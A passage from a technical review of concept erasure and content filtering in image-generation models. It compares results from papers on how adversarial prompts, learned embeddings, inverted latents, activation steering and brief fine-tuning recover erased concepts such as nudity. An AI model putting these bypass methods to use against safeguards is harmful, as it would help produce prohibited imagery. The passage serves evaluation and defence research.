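Measurements of STEREO's robustness also vary between papers. For nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk, Chatthee and colleagues report an attack success rate of 8%, Li and colleagues 14.08%, and the S-GRACE paper 30.99%. All three found STEREO much more robust than ESD.

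The defences also rank differently under the two attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses typed prompts, succeeded far more often against DUO and Push–Pull than CCE, which uses learned embeddings, although Nguyen and colleagues consider CCE harder to resist. SuMa had resisted both attacks on narrow concepts, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 83% of the time on nudity. A defence that withstands learned embeddings may therefore fail against typed prompts.

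For celebrities and artistic styles, Chatthee and colleagues also compared pictures of 50 other celebrities and 50 other styles before and after each edit. Push–Pull best balanced erasing the target with preserving these other celebrities and styles. They conclude that existing methods can preserve everyday subjects but still damage subjects closely related to the target.

On the transformer-based FLUX, ESD removed the target concepts completely but had a CMMD of 1,512, compared with 240 for Push–Pull. UCE had a CMMD of 268 and left the target recognisable in 33% of pictures. Chatthee and colleagues suggest that adding STEREO's search would make Push–Pull more robust, but they give no results for the combination.

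## Is an erased concept gone, or only harder to reach?

Every defence described so far fails against some input. An edit may leave the concept intact and only block the usual ways of reaching it, or it may destroy most of the concept and leave traces that a thorough search can find. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because users can then retrain the model.

### Two accounts of erasure

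A picture without the erased concept is little proof that the concept is gone from the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a string of random letters. They propose two explanations of how an edit might stop a concept from appearing.

Guidance-based avoidance changes how the prompt steers generation. The concept's name now steers the model towards something else, but the model can still draw the concept if another input steers it there. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw the concept from any input. The name still steers the model towards the concept, but the model produces something similar instead.

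Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, express the usual goal of erasure as a condition on the model's probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x \in X_{target} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in C_{target}$$

Here *X* is the set of prohibited pictures and *C* is the limited set of prompts the developer targeted. A model could satisfy the condition through avoidance alone, because the condition doesn't cover other prompts, or the same prompts after a small change to the weights.

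The two accounts predict different test results. If the model only avoids the concept, a tester should be able to bring it back by finding a new input or supplying a visual hint, and the model should draw other subjects almost as well as before. The concept's name should produce varied pictures, much like those the model draws with no prompt. If the concept has been removed, new inputs and visual hints should fail to bring it back, the model's drawings of related subjects should get worse by a larger amount, and the name should keep producing the same substitute.

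How a method was derived doesn't settle whether it removes a concept or only makes it harder to reach. ESD's developers derived it as a way to make pictures of the concept less probable, which sounds like removal, but its training changes the model's predictions only for the concept's name.

### How seven methods behaved

Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. They tested UCE, STEREO, the two versions of ESD and three other methods. RECE repeats a fast edit like UCE's on vectors that still produce the concept. The task-vector method subtracts weight changes, as Moderator does. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on pictures of the concept.

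They then tried to recover each concept. They used textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk to search for inputs that would make the edited model produce it. In a completion test, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture. Another test added extra random noise during generation to widen the range of possible pictures, and kept the best of 24 attempts. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead gives recognition of other concepts.

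| Method | Concept's name | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
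| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

All seven methods passed the usual test, which prompts the model with the concept's name. The other tests often recovered the concept after erasure with UCE or either version of ESD, and these methods did little damage to other concepts, as expected if they avoid the concept rather than remove it. Gradient ascent behaved most like removal. It resisted every test in the table, but other concepts were recognisable in only 52% of its pictures, compared with about 78% for the unedited model in the same study.

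STEREO, which uses adversarial training in its first stage, resisted the searches but was less robust when completing images that the original model had started. When STEREO's model took over after ten steps, it produced the erased concept in 21.2% of images, over six times the rate for gradient ascent. Resistance to one kind of search also did not reliably predict resistance to others. RECE, which also searches for inputs to erase, yielded the concept to UnlearnDiffAtk only 7.2% of the time but to textual inversion 58.2% of the time.

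The noise test also showed that erasure can depend on the sampler, the program that carries out the denoising steps. Models edited with ESD or UCE almost never drew the concept with a deterministic sampler. With a standard sampler that adds some randomness at each step, the classifier recognised the concept in 13% to 20% of pictures. An operator could therefore weaken the erasure just by changing a routine setting.

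Lu and colleagues also hid the centre of a picture and had each model fill it in. The classifier's results are not very informative here, because it saw the whole picture, including parts the model had not drawn. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more useful, and they fit the two accounts less well. ESD-u drew less of the concept (23.9) than gradient ascent did (24.8). The task-vector method, which had resisted textual inversion, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

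Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the edits to see what replaced each concept. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD produced more varied pictures, as the accounts predict. But the researchers acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too, and that the division between the accounts is not absolute.

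Resistance is also weak evidence of selective removal when a method damages the whole model. Gradient ascent may block a concept partly because it makes the model worse at drawing many things. The study covered only concepts with a fairly definite appearance and left out abstract ones such as violence, which adversarial training had struggled to erase.

### Inputs that bypass the prompt

Most concept erasure acts on the link between words and pictures, but people also use these models to edit existing images and personalise the models with new subjects. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared typed prompts with learned embeddings and inverted latents. An inverted latent is starting noise calculated backwards from an existing picture, so that generating from it should roughly reproduce that picture.

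Researchers erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD, UCE and the adversarially trained Receler. They calculated the embedding or latent with the edited model in white-box tests, and with the original model in black-box tests before transferring it to the edited one. Even the black-box tests require someone to feed embeddings or latents into the edited model.

The table shows how often an object detector found the erased class. The inverted-latent tests used an empty prompt.

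| Input | No defence | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | – | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | – | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, black-box | – | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, white-box | – | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

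Receler's adversarial training helped when the input passed through the text side of the model. Adversarial prompts worked no better against it than ordinary ones, and it resisted learned embeddings better than ESD and UCE did. It had no advantage against white-box inverted latents. Adding the concept's name to the prompt lowered the recovery rate, but the rate stayed above 50%. This is consistent with the model avoiding the concept rather than having lost it, since the name triggers the edit and an empty prompt does not.

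But inverted latents, used as the starting noise, already contain information about the picture, so high recovery rates with them don't prove that the model has kept the concept. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an unrestricted search for such noise could make even an untrained, randomly initialised network reproduce the target. They therefore penalised the search when the latent became far smaller than normal diffusion would produce, which suppressed these false recoveries.

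With this restriction and no text, Xiang and colleagues recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn in 92% of cases and from STEREO in 97%. Typed-prompt attacks in the same comparison succeeded at most about 25% of the time against either. For Van Gogh's style, the text-free test succeeded 68% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 46% against STEREO. These results are better evidence that something survives the edit, but a random network is a weak control because it cannot draw anything. A model trained on ordinary pictures but never on the erased concept would show more clearly how much of the recovery comes from the supplied picture.

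A related attack, IVO, keeps the ordinary prompt and adjusts only the starting noise. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that its success rate, averaged over six concepts, was 57.5% against AdvUnlearn, 59.6% against STEREO and 97.3% against AEGIS. The test allowed up to 30 pictures per prompt and counted a success if any of them showed the concept. Against ESD, replacing the picture-based starting noise with random noise lowered the rate from 95% to 61%, so the supplied picture explained only part of the recovery. Even with random starting noise, the attack used the original model's predictions to guide its search.

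The same comparison weakens the evidence that AEGIS resists attacks made through typed prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS 72.5% of the time on average, far more often than in tests by AEGIS's developers.

Weng and colleagues also built IRECE, a defence that runs during generation. At one early denoising step, it uses cross-attention to find the regions that respond to the prohibited concept, replaces them with fresh noise and lets generation continue. In the white-box inverted-latent test, IRECE reduced recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Sometimes the object disappeared, and sometimes another object took its place.

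IRECE needs no retraining and left the rest of the picture largely unchanged, but over a third of the test pictures still showed the concept. It suits a service that accepts images as well as text. As with SLD, anyone running a model with public weights could leave it out.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

Liu and Zhang tested whether light retraining could undo erasure by ESD and UCE. They erased ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tried two kinds of fine-tuning. One reverses ESD's objective to strengthen the model's response to the erased concept. The other is DreamBooth, a common personalisation technique that teaches a model a subject from a few example pictures. The table gives a classifier's average accuracy in recognising the ten objects.

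| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Reversed ESD restored objects erased with ESD to about their original level, but DreamBooth worked better on models edited with UCE. In a separate timing test on one object, every recovery took under seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

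Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppressed the concepts without removing them. The speed of recovery supports this, but their study had no control model that had never learned the concepts, so it cannot distinguish recovering them from learning them anew. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on example pictures, and some of its results exceeded the original model's, so the fine-tuning must have added something new in those cases. After UCE erased chain saws, DreamBooth raised recognition to 98.5%, compared with 77.25% for the original model. After ESD erased Rembrandt's style, DreamBooth raised the similarity score to 0.870, compared with 0.186 for the original model.

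The reversed-ESD result is uncertain for a different reason. The paper doesn't make clear whether the training target comes from the erased model or the original. Training on a target from the original model would copy the erased knowledge back in.

*UNO* (2025) includes the missing control, a model retrained without the relevant data, and gives it and the unlearned models the same brief fine-tuning. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, every unlearned model recovered more of the erased class than the control did, which suggests that knowledge had survived, but on MNIST's handwritten digits every unlearned model recovered less. *UNO* also found ESD-style concept erasure particularly resistant to relearning from a few examples, so the quick recovery in Stable Diffusion may not extend to every model and dataset.

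Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures can also separate recovery from new learning, because those pictures contain no examples of the erased concept. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported that ordinary fine-tuning could revive erased concepts, even for harmless prompts. After cars were erased with MACE and the model was trained further, a request for an aeroplane could produce a car. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), 50 unrelated pictures were enough to bring back golf balls erased with ESD-u. Receler was the most resistant of the existing methods tested.

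*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests how an erased concept can return. It studied networks much simpler than Stable Diffusion, small enough for researchers to read what each part computes. After erasure, training on unrelated data partly reversed the weight changes made during erasure, more consistently than random drift would explain. The original network had used some of the same features for the erased concept and for other concepts, so strengthening the other concepts could also restore the erased one. It is unknown whether Stable Diffusion recovers erased concepts in the same way.

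This evidence points to avoidance for ESD and MACE but is harder to interpret for AdvUnlearn. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tests several erasure methods by training small adapters on 2,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style. After 100 training steps, 72.5% of AdvUnlearn's pictures still lacked the style, compared with 1.5% to 18.5% for ESD, UCE and two other methods. The paper's own method, CeFlune, fell from 99% to zero, although it had been the most resistant on average to five attacks that did not change the model's weights.

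AdvUnlearn probably owes much of its result to editing the text encoder. The adapters changed only the denoiser and left the edited encoder in place, but a user could easily replace that encoder.

Researchers have begun to study fine-tuning on newer models and to design edits that resist it. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) tests relearning on the transformer-based FLUX.1-dev as well as Stable Diffusion v1.4. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes an unlearning method that was harder to reverse in its developers' tests.

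### Restoring a concept from inside the model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers during generation, without changing the weights or prompts. They chose what to change using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features selected from a much larger set.

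The researchers gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that described the same scene with and without the erased concept, such as one with a cat and one with a dog. They looked for features that distinguished the two prompts much better in the original model than in the edited one. They combined the original model's values for about 30 of these features into a fixed signal and added it to the edited model's activations. As a control, they applied the same values to randomly chosen features. They ran the final tests on scenes they had not used to build the signal.

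The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Of the 78 method-concept combinations, 67 had enough usable pictures. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the chosen signal outperformed the random one by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test.

| Type of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 |
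| Nudity | 5 | 5 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The total of 40 recoveries is somewhat generous because it counts a recovery under either of the two rules the researchers tried for choosing which layers to change. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37 recoveries. Shi and colleagues also based some design choices on test results, so they describe this part of the study as exploratory.

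They also ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, fixing the procedure before generating any pictures. A detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen signal and in none with the random one, compared with 21 for the original model. The gain of about 15 percentage points would have been too small to count as recovery in the main audit. In a separate sample, three people judged whether pictures showed both a recognisable cat and the requested scene. Ten of 20 pictures with the chosen signal passed, compared with one of 20 with the random signal. A small trial on FLUX.1-schnell showed little difference, with 11 successes in 48 against 8.

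Many partial recoveries contained only fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. When the researchers added an early version of the cat signal to requests for dogs, a classifier found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without it. The signal therefore carries a good deal of information about cats from the original model. The audit shows that the edited model can still turn that information into a picture, but it doesn't show that the model could have supplied the information itself. Shi and colleagues leave open how much knowledge of the concept remains.

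Five of the six methods edited only cross-attention. Their high recovery rates for objects suggest that the rest of the denoiser can still generate the concept once it receives the right signal. The only objects that resisted recovery were cats and fire hydrants erased with ESD-u, which edits the layers outside cross-attention. ESD-u had also been more resistant than ESD-x in most of the tests by Lu and colleagues. The audit did not include AdvUnlearn, RACE, Receler or STEREO.

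### Does a safeguard have to remove the concept?

A safeguard can be useful without removing anything if it makes prohibited pictures hard enough to obtain. This argument is fairly strong for a hosted service that accepts only text. Its users cannot supply latents, change the sampler or retrain the model, so they cannot use most of the recovery methods described above. Adversarial training substantially reduced the success of the attacks that remain. Adversarial prompts recovered the concept in 14.8% of pictures from Receler, which is adversarially trained, compared with 66.7% from ESD. The service can also limit repeated attempts, which would have stopped some of the people who eventually got past Moderator.

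The argument is weaker for services that also offer image editing or personalisation. Image editing may let users start from a picture that contains the concept, and personalisation may let them train the model on examples of it. A service that offers either would need to test the erasure with that feature, since success against typed prompts is little evidence that the erasure will hold there.

Making a concept harder to reach offers much less protection when the model's weights are public. Fine-tuning can restore the concept in minutes on one graphics card, and one person can then share the restored model with everyone else. A developer who adapts the model to an unrelated purpose may also bring back part of an erased concept by accident.

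Some of these tests assume more access than an attacker would have. The sparse-autoencoder audit and IVO both need the original model as well as the edited one. The original is easy to get for Stable Diffusion v1.4, but anyone who has it can generate the erased concept without attacking the edited model. Erasure offers more protection when a developer releases the edited weights and keeps the originals private. The most relevant tests for such a release need only the edited model. They include white-box learned embeddings and fine-tuning on images from other sources, and ESD and UCE did badly on both.

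## Do the defences hold in current models, and how do they compare with filters?

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022. Image models have since changed in design, and newer ones tend to produce unsafe pictures more often. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of pictures that their judge flagged rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, perhaps because developers filter nudity from their training data more carefully than anything else. Part of the rise may be because newer models draw whatever users request more convincingly.

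### What changed after Stable Diffusion v1.4

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer as the denoiser and train it by a method called rectified flow. The denoiser no longer predicts the noise in a latent. It predicts a velocity, *v*, which points from the noise *x*₀ towards the clean latent *x*₁. Training mixes the two along a straight line:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

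Here *t* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent. If a number is 0.2 in the noise and 0.8 in the clean latent, its velocity is 0.6 and its value halfway along the line is 0.5.

ESD can be adapted to this change fairly easily, because a developer can apply the same subtraction to velocities. The difference in attention layers is a bigger obstacle. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 the prompt enters through separate cross-attention layers, and UCE, MACE and ESD-x all edit those layers. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that FLUX has no such layers. Its transformer joins the vectors for the prompt and the picture into one sequence and computes attention over the whole sequence. To use an older method on FLUX, a developer must therefore choose other weights to edit, and Fan and colleagues report that such adaptations often remove only part of the concept.

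The text encoder has changed too. Stable Diffusion v1.4 used CLIP, while FLUX.1 relies on T5, a language model built to represent whole sentences. When Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that use the encoder's similarity scores to find related words would therefore pick unrelated ones. T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, so searching for adversarial prompts during training takes much more computation.

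FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, released in 2026, uses an eight-billion-parameter language model as its text encoder, which makes the encoder nearly as large as the denoiser. AdvUnlearn was designed to train the text encoder partly because it was the smaller component, and that reason is weaker here.

### EraseAnything++ on FLUX.1

Fan and colleagues designed EraseAnything++ for this newer architecture. It keeps ESD's target, with velocities in place of noise, and trains small LoRA adapters on the layers that turn the prompt's vectors into queries and keys. A second loss reduces the attention from the image to the concept's word. Switching off that attention during generation had worked on plain prompts but failed when the wording changed slightly. The method also shuffles the words of each training prompt so that the edit doesn't depend on where the concept's name appears.

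To protect other subjects, the method keeps the velocities for harmless concepts close to their original values. It also makes the attention pattern for the concept's word resemble the patterns for unrelated words, chosen by GPT-4o, and differ from those for its synonyms. (As printed, minimising the formula for this last loss would do the reverse.)

The erasing and protecting losses often conflict, and EraseAnything++ handles this much as AEGIS does. Let *g*ₑ be the gradient of the erasing loss and *g*ₚ that of the protecting loss. The update direction is

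$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{-\langle g_p, g_e\rangle - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

The tolerance ε sets how much a single step may harm other concepts. With the gradients from the AEGIS example, *g*ₑ = (1, −2) and *g*ₚ = (0, 1), a tolerance of zero gives *d* = (1, 0), which removes the conflict. A tolerance of 0.5 gives (1, −0.5), which lets the erasure continue with limited harm to those concepts. Computing both gradients would double the work of each step, so the program estimates λ from how much the protecting loss has just changed.

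Fan and colleagues erased nudity from the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1 [dev] and compared their method with adapted versions of older ones. They used a detector to count exposed body parts in pictures generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, and measured FID and CLIP scores on 10,000 everyday captions. Most of the parts the detector found in the original model's pictures were armpits, bellies and feet, so the table also gives the count without them.

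| Method | All body parts | Without armpits, bellies and feet | FID | CLIP score | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 605 | 228 | 21.32 | 30.87 | – | – |
| ESD-x | 506 | 199 | 23.08 | 28.44 | 76.14% | 86.24% |
| ESD-u | 312 | 107 | 22.48 | 28.07 | 70.64% | 89.91% |
| MACE | 256 | 112 | 24.15 | 29.52 | 79.81% | 85.32% |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 78 | 22.37 | 29.13 | – | – |
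| UCE | 173 | 58 | 30.71 | 24.56 | 77.98% | – |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 58 | 21.67 | 30.35 | 68.80% | 86.24% |

ESD-u cut the full count by 48%, whereas its developers reported 83% on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The two tests may have used different detector settings, but the smaller cut fits the expectation that old edits transfer poorly. UCE removed as much of the more explicit nudity as EraseAnything++ did, but it did much more damage to other pictures. AdvUnlearn transferred better than ESD and did only modest damage.

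These methods do much worse under attack. Fan and colleagues write that their method, EraseAnything++, had the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, but their table supports this only for UnlearnDiffAtk, where the rate was still 68.80%. MACE did slightly better against ReFlux, and ESD-x did better against the older Ring-A-Bell prompts, letting through 11.01% compared with 22.93% for EraseAnything++. None of these methods gives FLUX.1 much protection against someone who searches for prompts that get past them.

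It is unclear whether adversarial training would help there, because the attack results don't include AdvUnlearn. UnlearnDiffAtk and ReFlux each succeeded more than 98% of the time against EAP, which Fan and colleagues call an adversarial training method. But EAP uses its adversarial search to protect unrelated concepts, not to find inputs that restore the erased one. TEA's low ASR on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is more encouraging, but TEA doesn't use this kind of adversarial training either.

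### What Black Forest Labs did to FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a developer moderating its own model before release. It covers the five open-weight models in the company's FLUX.2 family and deals with two kinds of unlawful content: child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

Black Forest Labs first filtered pornography, several kinds of nudity and known abuse images out of the training data. It then fine-tuned the trained models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded pictures. The company does not name the fine-tuning method. Between rounds, an outside firm, Cinder, tested the models, and the company used the results to guide further fine-tuning. This partly resembles adversarial training, since the developer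 responds to attacks on the current version, but the search for attacks took place between rounds of training and not before each update.

The tests used about 3,800 prompts, and human labellers judged the pictures. Fine-tuning reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The released models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, and the smaller [klein] models produced the fewest.

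These are large reductions in a current model, measured by people instead of a classifier. But Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests, published the results itself and gives only relative rates. A 77% reduction would leave failures on 11.5% of the prompts if an early checkpoint had failed on half of them, but on only about 1% if it had failed on 5%. The comparison with other companies' models is also uneven, because Cinder tested image editing only on models that support it. The statement doesn't report how the fine-tuning affected harmless pictures.

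A larger gap is that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning after release, which had quickly restored concepts erased from older models. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make this harder, but gives no evidence. According to the *FLUX.2-dev* model card, the licence requires anyone who runs that model to use filters or manual review, and the company may randomly check known operators. The two smallest [klein] models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement, so their protection depends more on the weights.

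Black Forest Labs doesn't rely on the weights alone either. In further tests with Cinder, standard moderation during deployment nearly eliminated the remaining violations.

### Filters inside and outside the generator

A service that runs its own model can place filters around the generator or build them into the generation process. Zeyu Wang, Xiaodan Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, compared the two arrangements on five recent open-weight models. Their outer system uses a text classifier to screen the prompt and an image classifier to check the finished picture. InGuard, their own system, has three components that work with the model's internal data:

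- A small classifier reads the text encoder's output and refuses the most serious prompts.
- For less serious ones, a component called SAGE changes the prompt's vectors. It removes the part of a vector that points towards a listed concept, so if that direction were the horizontal axis, (3, 4) would become (0, 4). SAGE mixes this result with the original vector, using more of it for words that seem more closely tied to the concept.
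- A detector examines the unfinished picture about halfway through denoising and can stop the process.

The halfway check takes advantage of rectified flow. Because training follows a straight line, the program can estimate the clean latent from any point along it:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

In the earlier example, the halfway value was 0.5 and the velocity 0.6, so the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is the correct final value. A real model's predictions are less exact, but the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was at most 1.71 points below that of a classifier run on finished pictures. Stopping at that stage saves at least half of the denoising steps.

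The test set, RevGen, contains 10,000 prompts about pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters, along with harmless prompts, some of them borderline. The safety rate is the share of all requests that produce no unsafe picture, counting refusals as safe. The disturbance rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or whose picture it noticeably changes.

| Model | Safety, no filter | Safety, outer | Safety, InGuard | Disturbance, outer | Disturbance, InGuard |
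|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

The two systems were about equally safe, but InGuard interfered with far fewer harmless requests. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because InGuard's developers set its refusal thresholds separately for each model but used one pair of thresholds for the outer text classifier throughout. They also trained the classifiers on prompts from the same pipeline that produced the test set, though from different source pictures, so both systems would probably do worse on unfamiliar requests.

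These results are better evidence about where to put a filter than about whether to filter or edit the model. Neither system changes the generator's weights, and much of InGuard's safety comes from refusing prompts or stopping generation. When SAGE alone was used to turn unsafe pictures into safe ones, it succeeded 67.6% of the time on FLUX.2 [klein] and only 29.9% on HunyuanImage.

RevGen's prompts did not come from a search against either system, so the table doesn't show how well the filters would resist a determined attacker. Older attack prompts wouldn't show this either, because many no longer work well. On the five undefended models, MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts produced pornography only 1% to 26% of the time, and I2P's sexual prompts 3% to 16%, though Ring-A-Bell's still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. A low rate on an old prompt set may therefore be due more to outdated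 prompts than to a strong defence.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at unfamiliar attacks. They show examples of two attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 that got past every defence they tried, whether inside or outside the generator. They also found that the internal defences could change the meaning of harmless pictures, while the external ones refused or returned a black image.

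Their own system, SafeGuider, works from the text encoder's vector for the marker that ends a prompt, much as AEIOU does. A small neural network classifies that vector as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, SafeGuider looks for a rewording that makes the vector safe while keeping as much of the original meaning as possible. The image model then draws from the altered prompt, so the user still gets a picture.

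Attacks that replace explicit words with indirect ones succeeded against SafeGuider at most 5.48% of the time, including types of attack it was not trained on. Attacks that insert odd strings of symbols succeeded at most 1.12% of the time. These prompts are easier to detect because their encoder representations least resemble those of ordinary language. Commercial checkers let through 2% to 99% of prompts, depending on the attack.

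SafeGuider was better at recognising unsafe prompts than at making their pictures safe. On unfamiliar attacks, it removed 82% to 89% of sexually explicit content. A service could avoid most of the remaining explicit content by refusing the prompts SafeGuider recognises as unsafe, but it would then no longer always return a picture. Qi and colleagues also applied SafeGuider to FLUX, though most of their evidence concerns Stable Diffusion.

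### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning prohibited content. The drop in nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 was an early sign that this helps, but the two versions also differed in other ways. In a controlled experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter rectified-flow transformer several times, changing only the training images. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which filters its own training data and supplied some of the computing power for the experiment.

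The unfiltered collection had 7.94 million pictures, and a classifier called LlavaGuard marked 1.2% of them as unsafe. The researchers removed the unsafe pictures for one model and duplicated them for others to raise their share of the collection. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts for unsafe content, and used LlavaGuard to classify the resulting images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures, harmless prompts | Unsafe pictures, unsafe prompts | Unsafe pictures, all prompts |
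|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

The effect appeared only with prompts for unsafe content. The paper calls these prompts adversarial, but a substantial portion came from sites such as Civitai, where people share models and prompts, so they partly reflect what real users type. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but the same pattern.

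The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million, the overall rate was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% in the full collection. Doubling the training time while keeping the proportion fixed barely changed the result. Removing the same fraction of unsafe images should therefore help a large collection about as much as a smaller one, at least between one and eight million images.

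Filtering the training data did no measurable harm to ordinary pictures. FID on everyday captions was 28.1 with the unsafe images removed and 27.9 with the original 1.2% left in, and the CLIP scores were nearly identical. Few of the weight edits described earlier did so little harm, but removing every flagged image lowered the overall rate by only four percentage points. The benefit was clearest for nudity and sexual content, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with the training data.

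Friedrich and colleagues investigated why a model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe ones. Classifier mistakes explained little of this, since keeping only images that all four classifiers labelled safe reduced the rate of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 13.6%. The training images were AI-generated, but switching to 1.5 million real photographs and other web images, filtered in the same way, raised the rate to 23.1%.

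The text encoder had a larger effect. A model trained with CLIP on the filtered data had an unsafe rate of 14.7%, and one trained with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP altered to remove unsafe meanings, had a rate of 9.6%. However, removing a single "unsafe" direction from the default encoder's output did not help. The most likely remaining explanation is that the denoiser combines harmless elements it has learned into unsafe scenes. Filtering individual images cannot prevent this unless it also removes those harmless elements.

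The benefit was also fragile. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning (20.6%). The models trained on unsafe images were still worse after the same fine-tuning. Since developers nearly always fine-tune a model before releasing it, they need to measure safety again afterwards.

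### Testing without illegal pictures

Friedrich and colleagues could not lawfully train or test their models on illegal material, and they warn that their results don't show whether any model produces it. The same legal restriction limits other research on this category, the most serious one. For example, outside researchers cannot simply repeat Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 and have to study substitute content.

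Child-safety organisations recommend that developers keep children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless proxy. They removed children from the training data and checked whether the model could still draw a child with glasses.

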